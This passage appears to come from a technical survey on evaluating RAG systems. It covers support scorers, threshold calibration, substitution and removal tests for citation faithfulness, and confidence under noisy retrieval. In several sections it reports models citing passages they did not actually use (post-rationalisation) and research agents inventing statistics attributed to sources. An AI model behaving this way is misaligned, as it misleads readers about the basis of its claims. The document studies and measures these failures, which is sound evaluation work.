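| MiniLM | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| MPNet | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Blend | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Entailment, general | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Entailment, with fact-checking | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
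| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The general entailment model scored highest on AttributedQA, at 0.90, but was close to chance on LFQA, at 0.53. BERTScore was the best scorer on LFQA but one of the worst on AttributedQA. No scorer did much better than chance on ExpertQA.

Long evidence is a more likely cause of the entailment model's failure on LFQA than long answers alone. The same model came first on HAGRID, which also has long answers but quotes short evidence. The evidence averages 321 words in LFQA and 103 in AttributedQA. But letting the model read twice as much text at once didn't help, and four datasets are too few to isolate the cause. Not all entailment models failed on LFQA, since the one with fact-checking data reached 0.72 and MiniCheck reached 0.85.

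### The cost of choosing by the average

An evaluator without labelled data might choose the scorer with the best average on published datasets. Ding and colleagues tested this rule by hiding one of the four main datasets, choosing the scorer with the best average on the other three, and then measuring how it did on the hidden one. Their published scores give these results:

| Hidden dataset | Scorer chosen | Its AUROC | Best AUROC available | Loss |
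|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.212 |
| LFQA | Entailment, general | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.378 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.041 |

The average loss is 0.172. Using MiniCheck on all four datasets would have lost only 0.044 on average, which makes it the steadiest of the eight. However, this is clear only in hindsight, from the results on all four datasets.

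A second test, on eight other datasets with 7,336 examples, gives MiniCheck some independent support. It scored best on four of the datasets and lost 0.015 on average and 0.099 at most. The general entailment model's scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.95 on the same datasets. MiniCheck is a sensible default, but its scores on existing datasets don't establish how well it will work on a new collection of documents.

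### What a language model judge fixed

Ding and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.8 to score support from 0 to 1. It reached 0.92 on AttributedQA, 0.88 on LFQA, 0.79 on Stanford-GenSearch and 0.73 on ExpertQA. It avoided the collapse on LFQA and did much better than the automatic scorers on ExpertQA, but BERTScore scored higher on LFQA and Stanford-GenSearch.

The comparison is inexact because the judge evaluated a sample of 480 examples and returned no usable score for 72 of them. If those 72 were unusually hard, excluding them would make the results look too good. Counting each missing score as 0.5 lowered the four AUROCs to between 0.71 and 0.89. The judge also cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers, and its scores could vary between runs.

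A second model judge cannot replace human labels. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled the same 160 examples, they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.83 but with people at only about 0.47. Judges that check rationales against retrieved evidence therefore need the same general tests as judges of any other rationale.

### Setting the threshold

AUROC measures only how well a scorer ranks claims. To report that a passage does or doesn't support a claim, the evaluator must also choose a threshold, and that choice can change the result severalfold.

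Goo and colleagues ran five scorers on the same cited answers from open models. The share of citations that counted as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Three of the scorers had almost the same AUROC on 208 human-labelled scientific claims, but very different thresholds:

| Scorer | AUROC | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.88 | 90% | 54% |
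| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 0.90 | 25% | 97% |

Much of the higher unsupported rate under strict scorers therefore comes from rejecting good citations. The scorers also flagged different citations. On 300 sentences, another scorer accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that any one of these three flagged. Published rates of unsupported citations are comparable only if the researchers used the same scorer and threshold.

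Human labels offer a principled way to set the threshold. Suppose the evaluator wants to catch at least a share 1 − α of unsupported claims and has *n* examples that people have labelled unsupported. Goo and colleagues sort the scores of these examples from lowest to highest and use the one at position *k*:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 unsupported examples and a target of 90%, *k* is 90. The evaluator flags every claim that scores at or below the 90th-lowest of these examples. On average, this catches at least 90% of new unsupported claims if they resemble the labelled ones.

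The labelled sample used to set the threshold needs errors like those the system really makes, and this condition is easy to violate. When Goo and colleagues set the threshold using claims paired with unrelated passages from the same paper, it caught 90% of similar errors but only 37% of harder ones, where the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim. Catching harder errors also means flagging more good citations, which increases human review.

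### Citations in research agents' reports

Long reports make every part of this check harder because their evidence comes from many pages and passes through many steps. Onweller and colleagues asked 14 models to write reports for 130 research questions. Among the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases.

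When the models could search more, a smaller share of their claims passed the factual check. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the pass rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Pass rates for links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report a figure for its agreement with human reviewers, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall is due to the judge's strictness.

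Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tried to find where such errors begin. They studied three open-source systems in which several agents search, take notes and pass them to an orchestrator, which writes the final report. They checked the text each system had originally retrieved, since web pages can change or disappear. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

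For each unsupported sentence, they compared the orchestrator's output with its inputs. If the sentence matched its inputs and carried the right citations, they moved back to the agent that wrote those inputs, and continued until they found the error or reached a source page. They sorted the errors into four types:

- The agent invented something that its inputs don't support.
- It used notes that had no citation.
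- It left out the citation altogether.
- It cited only some of the sources that the sentence needs.

In AI-Q's final reports, 85% of the errors began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the errors were invented content, and most of the others were citation problems. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were invented content, often a precise statistic cited to a page that doesn't contain it. A missing citation and an invented statistic both lower citation recall, but the invented statistic is far more likely to mislead a reader.

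Telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall from 64.5% to 69.6% on 50 questions. The standard errors were three to four points, so the true size of the gain is uncertain.

Human agreement limits how far these percentages can be trusted. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) had experts and a judge assess the same claims in scientific reports. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) compares a judge with three annotators on five ways of classifying citation failures, with 200 samples for each.

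| Study | What they judged | People with one another | Automatic method with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirsch and colleagues | Type of error, if any, in 50 sentences | Kappa 0.71 | Kappa 0.62 (76% of labels) |
| Hwang and colleagues | Whether the citations fully support a claim | Not reported | 69% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Whether a citation supports its claim at least partly | Not reported | 75% |
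| *Verified Misguidance* | Five classifications of citations | Alpha of at least 0.81 | Kappa 0.79 to 0.88 |

Unlike alpha and kappa, the raw percentages don't correct for chance agreement, so they look better than they would with that correction. When Hwang and colleagues' judge disagreed with the experts, it was usually more lenient than they were.

Agreement between the judge and experts was also lower when the experts knew the topic better. Hwang and colleagues asked which of two reports had better citation recall. The judge agreed with experts in 63% of 60 comparisons on questions near their field, but in 53% of 75 comparisons on questions the experts had written about their own specialities. These samples are small, but the drop may be because specialists expect more from a citation than a general reader does.

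### Choosing and validating a scorer

The following procedure combines recommendations from Ding, Goo and Hwang and their colleagues with the precautions above. No study has tested the whole sequence.

1. Write down what counts as support. Decide whether the cited passages must entail the whole claim, whether partial support counts, and how much background knowledge a reader may add. Give the human labellers and the scorer the same instructions.
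2. Draw a random sample of claims from the system under evaluation, with the original text of every cited passage. Include long passages and claims that need several sources. To set a threshold, aim for about 200 unsupported claims, because Goo and colleagues found that small samples made simple thresholds unreliable.
3. Have two people label each claim independently, and a third settle disagreements. Use specialists if specialists will rely on the answers. Report how often the first two agreed.
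4. Divide the sample into two halves, keeping all the claims from one answer in the same half.
5. Run several scorers on the first half. MiniCheck, an entailment model, BERTScore and a language model judge would be a reasonable set. Join the passages cited for a claim before scoring, and make sure that the scorer reads all of the text. Goo and colleagues warn that checking only the beginning of a passage can multiply the apparent rate of unsupported citations.
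6. Compare AUROCs with their margins of error, and look at short and long evidence separately. Count the examples that a scorer fails to score. If two scorers are about equally good, choose the cheaper one.
7. Set the threshold on the first half, according to whether it is worse to miss an unsupported claim or to flag a good one. Then measure both kinds of error on the second half.
8. Publish the scorer's name and version, the threshold, both error rates and any exclusions. Repeat the validation on a fresh sample when the documents, the answering model or the scorer changes.

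## Testing whether the model used the evidence it cites

A model can cite a page that fully supports a claim without having used the page to produce that claim. Language models learn many facts in training, so a model can answer from memory and then cite whichever retrieved passage agrees. Such a citation passes an entailment check and also satisfies a careful reader who opens the page.

A model may answer from memory and then cite a passage that supports the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this *post-rationalisation*. In its example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given two passages, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the nightlife passage, any reader can see the mistake. Citing the other passage is correct,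 but readers can't tell from the text whether the model took the answer from that passage or already knew it.

### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues count a citation as *correct* if the cited passage supports the statement. To be *faithful*, it must meet three conditions:

- The passage is one of those the model received.
- The passage supports the statement.
- The passage had a causal effect on the statement.

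Every faithful citation is therefore also correct, whereas a faithful rationale need not support its answer.

A reader checking whether a claim is true can often ignore whether the model used the page it cites. If a model says a kettle's warranty covers limescale, and the reader opens the current warranty page and finds that it does, the claim has good support even if the model didn't use that page. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) argue in *Cited but Unused* that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. That seems too strong for a reader who checks the page. But a model that starts from its answer may cite the one page that agrees and ignore two that don't.

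Where a claim came from matters more when the documents change. A model that answers from memory may keep giving the old warranty terms after the shop replaces the page, and correcting the page won't fix a wrong answer that never came from it. Wallat and colleagues also point to law and medicine, where documents are complex and readers may struggle to judge whether they support the answer. These readers rely partly on the citation as a sign that the model used the source.

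### The substitution test

Abbas and colleagues find out where a claim came from by changing the evidence:

1. Ask a question with retrieved passages, and find a value, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
2. Skip the case if the question also contains the value.
3. Replace the value with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
4. Ask again and see which value comes back.

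Suppose the question is what year Canberra dates from. The passages give 1913, and so does the model. The evaluator changes every 1913 in the passages to 1941 and asks again. These invented answers cover the possible outcomes:

| New answer | What the model did | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra dates from 1941 [1]." | It followed the passages. | From the passages |
| "Canberra dates from 1913 [1]." | It kept a value that no passage now contains. | From memory |
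| "Canberra dates from 1941 [1], but this looks like an error, because the usual date is 1913." | It reported the new value and objected to it. | From the passages, with a flagged conflict |
| "Canberra dates from 1941 [1] or 1913 [2]." | It gave both values without objecting. | Undetermined |
| "Canberra dates from the early twentieth century [1]." | It gave neither value. | Undetermined |

The label depends on what the model does after the passages are edited, so assigning it doesn't require guessing what happened inside the model. A claim the model takes from the passages can be absurd, as when Qwen2.5 7B followed an edited passage and dated the first iPhone to 1967. In another case, it correctly wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037, but cited two passages that had been edited to give 1866.

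### How often the old value came back

Abbas and colleagues ran the test on six open-weight models, using 800 factual questions from the ASQA dataset and five retrieved passages per question. The percentages below leave out undetermined cases.

| Model | Claims from memory | 95% interval | Claims from memory that carried a citation | Flagged conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 1 of 6 | 0 |
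| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 12 of 27 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 36 of 38 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 35 of 35 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 50 of 56 | 140 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 66 of 70 | 5 |

The four larger models added citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same rate as for claims from the passages. Readers could therefore tell almost nothing about a claim's origin from whether it had a citation. None of the citations on claims from memory could be correct, because no passage contained the value after the edit.

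The rate also depended on how far the new date was from the true one:

| Size of the change | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects a date 150 years off may be using good judgement. Abbas and colleagues accept this, and describe the rate as a measure of resistance to contradicting evidence rather than of provenance in general. The figures for the smallest change are the best estimates of provenance, because the false date is easy to believe.

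The share of Qwen2.5 7B's claims that came from memory was 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference. On two other datasets, the rates were 4.5% and 2.4%, but these are based on only four and three such claims.

### Larger models

Within the Qwen family, the rate rose with model size, although the intervals for the three largest models overlap. Abbas and colleagues suggest that even larger models might rely more on memory, but they tested no models above 14 billion parameters.

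A similar experiment on commercial models gives little support for that prediction. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models answered first and then saw the sentence, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. The models were also less likely to give up well-known facts than obscure ones.

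The instructions made an even larger difference. Models followed the sentence nearly every time when instructed to use only the document, but 6% to 71% of the time when instructed to use their own knowledge. These models were given one sentence instead of five passages and didn't have to cite anything, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those for Qwen and Llama. An evaluator should run the substitution test with the same prompt and number of passages as the real system.

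### Errors in the labels

The first version of the substitution test had a serious flaw because Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text, but the model could still read 2016 in the title. If the model gave 2016, the test wrongly counted it as a claim from memory.

They found the error because human annotators disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, and 15 of the disagreements had this cause. Editing the titles and excluding questions that contained the value lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

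Subtler clues can survive a thorough edit. If an edit changes Canberra's founding date to 1941 but the passage still describes the city's tenth anniversary in 1923, the new date looks wrong. Jeripity Venkata uses this kind of inconsistency to explain a large gap between two earlier studies. In one, researchers only swapped names in existing passages, and models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. In the other, the false passages were fluent and consistent, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

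After correcting the titles, Abbas and colleagues had three new annotators label 120 answers from Qwen2.5 14B. The annotators' majority label matched the automatic label 82.8% of the time (kappa = 0.658). Pairs of annotators agreed with each other 75% to 81% of the time, so the automatic labels matched the majority about as well as could be expected.

In 18 of the program's 20 disagreements with the majority, the program credited the answer to the passages and the people credited it to memory. In 15 of these, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it. How to count such answers is partly a matter of definition, and the choice has a large effect for this model, which flagged a conflict in about a quarter of all cases. Leaving them out would raise its rate of claims from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. It makes sense to report flagged conflicts separately, since they alert the reader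 to the problem.

More fundamentally, the test changes the situation it is meant to measure. Wallat and colleagues point out that a model can use a passage faithfully, then fall back on memory once the passage is altered. The test would wrongly attribute the original claim to memory. The opposite error is also possible, since a model may answer 1913 from memory while the passages agree, then switch to 1941 when the passages are changed to say 1941. Substitution therefore shows which source the model follows when the two conflict, which is good but incomplete evidence of which source it used originally.

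### A weak checker or a limit of principle?

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an entailment model could identify claims that a model had made from memory. Its AUROC was statistically indistinguishable from 0.5, the level expected from guessing, on claims from each of the six models. Three other entailment models did little better, and the average for all four was 0.53. The researchers consider the failure structural because a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer, so checking whether the citation supports the answer finds nothing wrong.

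That explanation doesn't fit the experiment, because the entailment model was reading edited passages that no longer agreed with the remembered values. For Qwen2.5 7B, the cited passage contained the claim's value for none of the 35 claims from memory, but for 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. Searching the passage for the value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.98. The entailment model instead gave the claims from memory a higher average score (0.329) than the claims from the passages (0.214).

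A weak checker may miss a substituted year. *AttributionBench* (2024) traced more than 66% of the errors in automatic checks of whether evidence supports a claim to missed details, such as numbers, dates and names.

A checker's own memory may also interfere with its grading. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges a false reference answer and asked them to grade the true answer against it. GPT-5 correctly rejected the true answer, which contradicted the reference, in 92% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of false answer. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5 72B did so in only 23% of cases. GPT-4o also often rejected answers that matched the false reference. These judges compared short answers rather than whole passages, but GPT-5's results suggest that a stronger checker could catch many of the contradictions that the entailment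 models missed.

Before the passage is edited, a model can produce the same sentence and citation whether it remembered 1913 or copied it from the passage. A checker that reads only the text must give both cases the same score, however accurate it is. It might do slightly better than chance by assuming that famous facts come from memory, but that would be a guess about the model and not a check of support.

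A fairer test of the structural explanation would score the original answers against the original passages, then use the substitution labels to compare the two groups. If the explanation is right, even an excellent checker should pass nearly all claims in both groups. Abbas and colleagues did not report this comparison.

### Planting words to move a citation

Substitution tests where an answer came from, but not how the model chooses its citation. Wallat and colleagues studied citation choice in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model designed for RAG. They took a short phrase from a cited statement, added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. Among answers that repeated the statement, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random and 57% of the time when it was relevant but previously uncited.

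In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. They then inserted four words from that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available.

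Planted words moved the citation in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on questions based on web pages. Another variant planted words in passages that the model already cited for a different sentence. The answer's citations included 79% to 90% of the altered passages, but they included 100% of the same passages without any planted words. The control was therefore essential for showing that the planted words had not raised the citation rate.

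Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was three percentage points worse on the web questions. This isn't surprising, because the rewards did not depend on whether the citations were faithful.

The experiment is ambiguous because the planted words are in the altered passage, so a model that cites it may only be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check the cases by hand. The results show that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the original answer came from memory.

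### Removing passages

A more direct approach is to remove a passage and see whether the answer changes. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, remove each retrieved passage in turn and compare the new answer with the original:

| | Removing it changes the output | Removing it changes little |
|---|---|---|
| The model cited the passage | Used | Cited without clear influence |
| The model didn't cite the passage | Influential but uncited | Little influence |

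In the paper's worked example, a model had to decide whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. One cited passage had little influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output. These counts may overstate the mismatch, because the measure includes changes in wording and citations even when the answer means the same. The cut-off for calling a passage influential is also usually the median influence for the question, so about half the passages count as influential whatever the model does.

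An answer that stays the same when evidence is removed is also hard to interpret. If two passages both give 1913 as the year Canberra was founded, removing either one leaves the other, so neither seems to matter. If the evaluator removes both and the model still answers 1913, it can evidently produce the date without the passages, but it may have used them when they were present. Substituting a different year in both passages avoids this problem because the model then has to choose between that year and the one it gives without them.

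Abbas and colleagues compared removal with their substitution labels. When they removed single passages and measured how much the claim's probability fell, the AUROC was 0.54 to 0.67. It averaged 0.79 when they removed all the passages and measured the effect only at the disputed value. Because the labels came from substitution, these scores show how well each removal method agrees with substitution, not how well it detects a claim's true origin.

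Even the better method mostly detected what the model knew. Qwen2.5 7B could produce 220 of the values without any passages, but when given edited passages, it followed them for 191 of those values. The method was also too inaccurate for flagging claims to users, because more than half of the flags would have been wrong for every model.

Removing evidence can also test a written rationale. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles one at a time from 354 forecasting questions. Changes in the forecast were only weakly related to changes in the reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.215 over 1,303 removals. The reasoning was therefore a poor guide to which articles had affected the forecast. However, the study measured changes in reasoning by comparing words and characters, which is a crude way to compare arguments.

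### Reading the model's internals

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B to find out what makes it add a citation. They ran the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. For example, the relevant document might state that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. They then used *activation patching*, which copies internal values from one run into the other, and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

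Many parts of the model contributed to the decision to cite, and none controlled it alone. Disrupting one part could remove more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring one part alone rarely brought a citation back. An important early step was matching a name in the question, such as Uganda, with the same name in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences.

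Strengthening the parts that favour citation restored more than 90% of missing citations in one test, and weakening others removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. These results are good evidence that these parts affect citation. Like the planting results, they also suggest that a fairly shallow match can be enough to produce a citation.

van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may choose a citation through a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. They did not trace how the model produces the answer, however, so they can't establish whether the two processes are separate. The patching experiments also covered only one fairly small model with one document at a time.

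A single input and output can't show whether a rationale is faithful, but changing the input and running the model again gives causal evidence. Methods that examine the model's internals are most useful for explaining why a citation appeared, and are not yet practical for checking individual answers.

### Choosing a test

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
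| Substitution | Whether the model follows the passages when they conflict with its memory | Which source it used when they agreed | Control over the passages, and one more response per changed value |
| Planting | Whether matching words attract a citation | Where the answer came from | Control over the passages, and one more response per planted phrase |
| Removing passages | Whether a passage affects the output | Whether an unchanged answer came from memory or another passage | Control over the passages, and one more response per passage |
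| Comparing probabilities with and without the passages | How much the passages changed the probability of a value | Whether the model used what it already knew | The model's token probabilities |
| Activation patching | Which internal parts affect the decision to cite | Whether a particular answer used the passage | The model's weights and internal values |

Substitution is the best starting point for most evaluations because it gives a clear result and works on commercial models that return only text. The change should be small and believable, and the evaluator should search the titles, the question and the rest of the passages for clues to the original value. If the model's responses vary from run to run, the evaluator should also repeat the question with the original passages, since some answers will change even when the passages don't.

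The test could also show whether the committed answer depends on the rationale's evidence. Suppose a customer asks whether a kettle is still under warranty after 30 months. The retrieved page gives a two-year warranty, and the system answers "No". If the evaluator changes the page to three years, the rationale's claim about the warranty length and the answer should both change. If the rationale now gives three years but the answer is still "No", the model has copied the new evidence without using it to decide. None of these studies tested substitution this way, so this is a proposed extension of the method. It works only when the edit reverses the correct answer, so someone has to choose the values by hand or check them carefully.

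## Measuring confidence when the answer depends on retrieval

A model that uses its retrieved documents faithfully can still be wrong. The search may have missed the right page, a retrieved page may contain false information, or the model may have misread it. Confidence in the answer has to account for all three risks.

Suppose a shop's system finds the right warranty page for 80% of questions, 95% of those pages are accurate, and the model reads an accurate page correctly 90% of the time. If the model has no other way to reach the answer, it is right about 68% of the time (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90). A model whose confidence reflects only how well it read the page might report 90%.

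### Why the search must run again

With retrieval, agreement between repeated responses depends on which passages the responses share. For a question *q*, an answer *a* and the possible sets of retrieved passages *c*:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_c P(c \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, c)$$

An evaluator who searches once and then samples 20 responses estimates $P(a \mid q, c)$ for only one set of passages $c$. Suppose a kettle's warranty used to last two years and now lasts three. The evaluator words the search in ten ways; six searches return a page with the new warranty, and four return a page with the old one. All 20 responses based on the new page give three years, and all 20 based on the old page give two. Confidence measured from either page alone is 1.0, but across the ten searches the confidence in "three years" is only 0.60.

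*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) uses the term *silent error* for a wrong answer that every sample agrees on, and *retrieval-state lock-in* for when the samples agree because they share the same defective retrieval. Silent errors also occur without retrieval, when a model repeats a false belief, so an evaluator has to change the passages to tell lock-in from a repeated false belief.

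Asking several different models doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same text. In one *TriShieldRAG* (2026) test, every retrieved passage was false. Models from three vendors agreed at a rate of 0.96 and were wrong 99% of the time.

A simple remedy is to reword the question, search again each time, and group the answers by meaning. For systems that search over several steps, *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that alters individual reasoning steps, which changes the next search query, the passages retrieved, and the reasoning that follows. Neither approach can detect an error that appears in every available page, so an important answer may still need checking against an independent source.

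### The same questions under five conditions

An evaluator can see how documents affect confidence by asking the same questions with five kinds of input. The full set is a reasoned combination of conditions from separate studies.

| Condition | What the model receives | How well-behaved confidence moves |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | The question alone | It matches accuracy from memory and serves as the baseline |
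| Sufficient | Passages that give the right answer | It rises with accuracy |
| Irrelevant | Passages about other subjects | It stays at the baseline |
| Conflicting | Passages that give a right and a wrong answer | It falls below the sufficient level, unless dates or sources settle the conflict |
| Containing an error | Passages that give only a wrong answer | It falls below the sufficient level if the model has reason to doubt them |

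*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) gives formal rules for how a model's uncertainty should change after retrieval. If the answer stays the same, uncertainty should fall when the passages support it, rise when they contradict it, and hardly change when they are irrelevant. If the answer changes, uncertainty should fall when the passages support the new answer and rise when they support the old one. These rules assume that the passages are true and don't contradict each other.

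In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption. Under their rules, a model should ignore irrelevant passages and rely on its memory when the passages conflict or don't help. The rule for conflicts is debatable, because a newer page may settle the matter and the model's memory may be as outdated as the older page.

The last condition can make a model that is well calibrated in ordinary use appear badly calibrated. A model with no information about a kettle can't distinguish a false warranty page from a true one. If 5% of a shop's pages are false, a confidence of 0.95 in answers from all of them could be well calibrated in ordinary use. But in a test made up only of false pages, nearly every answer would be wrong and ECE would be about 0.95. Separate results for questions the model answers correctly without documents are more informative, because the model then has information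 that should lower its confidence in the false passage.

Here are invented results for 100 questions:

| Condition | Accuracy | Average confidence | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.40 | 0.55 | – | – |
| Sufficient | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Irrelevant | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Conflicting | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.20 | +0.35 |
| Containing an error | 0.10 | 0.91 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

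This system looks well calibrated with sufficient documents, but almost any document makes it confident. Irrelevant passages raise its confidence by 0.20 without adding any correct answers, and it is almost as confident with conflicting evidence as with good evidence. Well-calibrated confidence would average about 0.40 with irrelevant passages and 0.60 with conflicting ones.

Every condition should use the same prompt and the same method of measuring confidence. The four conditions with documents should also have the same number of passages, in random order. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), which tests when models decline to answer, uses five passages throughout. It would also be useful to include a set of passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer, because real searches return these more often than unrelated text.

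### What noisy passages do to stated confidence

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind. They asked models for an answer and a stated confidence on four sets of factual questions, and controlled which passages each model received. These are average ECEs for Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and a version of it that DeepSeek trained to reason (2025). The ranges show how ECE varied with the position of the right passage.

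| Passages | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek version |
|---|---|---|
| One with the right answer | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| The same, plus two on topic but unhelpful | 0.139–0.145 | 0.127–0.137 |
| The same, plus two irrelevant | 0.162–0.164 | 0.116–0.124 |
| The same, plus two with wrong answers | 0.445–0.525 | 0.462–0.509 |
| Only irrelevant passages | 0.273 | – |
| Only passages with wrong answers | 0.777 | – |

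Adding unhelpful or irrelevant passages raised average confidence on the two datasets for which Liu and colleagues plotted it, even though the right passage was still included. The effect on ECE was clear for Llama but small for the DeepSeek version.

Passages with wrong answers harmed calibration far more. The models stayed about as confident as they were with the right passage alone, but their calibration became much worse. In one case, Llama saw three different names for a cartoon character's home planet, noted the conflict, picked a wrong name and reported 80% confidence. The test was severe because the models saw two false passages alongside one true passage.

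Training on about 2,000 examples of the NOVA rules lowered Llama's average ECE on mixed passages from 0.411 to 0.266. It also lowered Llama's accuracy by about five points, although the other three models became slightly more accurate. All four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for larger ones.

### Why closed-book measures fail

Measures designed for answers from memory, such as token probability and semantic entropy, estimate how much a model's output could vary. Adding text to the prompt usually reduces that variation, whether or not the text is useful.

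Soudani and colleagues tested seven such measures on Llama 2 7B (2023) and Mistral 7B v0.3 (2024). One is roughly a count of the different meanings among ten responses. For Mistral on PopQA, it averaged 4.18 without documents and 1.08 with either relevant or irrelevant ones, so by this measure irrelevant documents made the model as certain as relevant ones did.

Llama 2's average entropy on PopQA fell from 1.29 to 1.11 when the model received irrelevant documents. But on questions where its answer stayed the same, entropy rose slightly, from 0.897 to 0.909, so the overall fall must have come from questions where the irrelevant text changed the answer.

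Refusals can create the same appearance of certainty. If a model responds ten times that the documents don't contain the answer, all ten responses have the same meaning, so an evaluator should separate refusals from answers before measuring agreement.

None of the measures satisfied all five of Soudani and colleagues' rules. They did worst when the passages contradicted the model's answer, where uncertainty should have risen but usually fell. The proposed repair multiplies the original uncertainty *U* by a factor that depends on what the passages support:

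$$U_{\text{new}} = (1.20 - 0.05E - 0.05R_1 - 0.90R_2)\,U$$

*E* is how closely the answers with and without documents agree. $R_1$ is how well the passages support the answer the model gave without documents, and $R_2$ is how well they support the answer it gave with documents. All three range from 0 to 1. If the answer changes, and the passages fully support the new answer and don't support the old one, the factor is 1.20 − 0.90 = 0.30 and uncertainty falls sharply. If the passages support only the old answer, the factor is 1.15 and uncertainty rises.

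With MiniCheck as the support scorer, this repair raised the AUROC of the meaning-count measure for Llama 2 from 0.62 to 0.72 on PopQA and from 0.64 to 0.74 on Natural Questions. It helps detect answers that don't match their evidence, but it doesn't help detect false evidence.

### Search tools and code tools

*Search agents* choose their own queries and can search many times before they answer. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared their confidence with that of agents that run computer code. They used Qwen2.5 3B (2024) in three forms: without tools, with tools it was prompted to use, and with tools it was trained to use. These are its average stated confidences on questions that all three forms got wrong:

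| Tool | Questions | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Web search | HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
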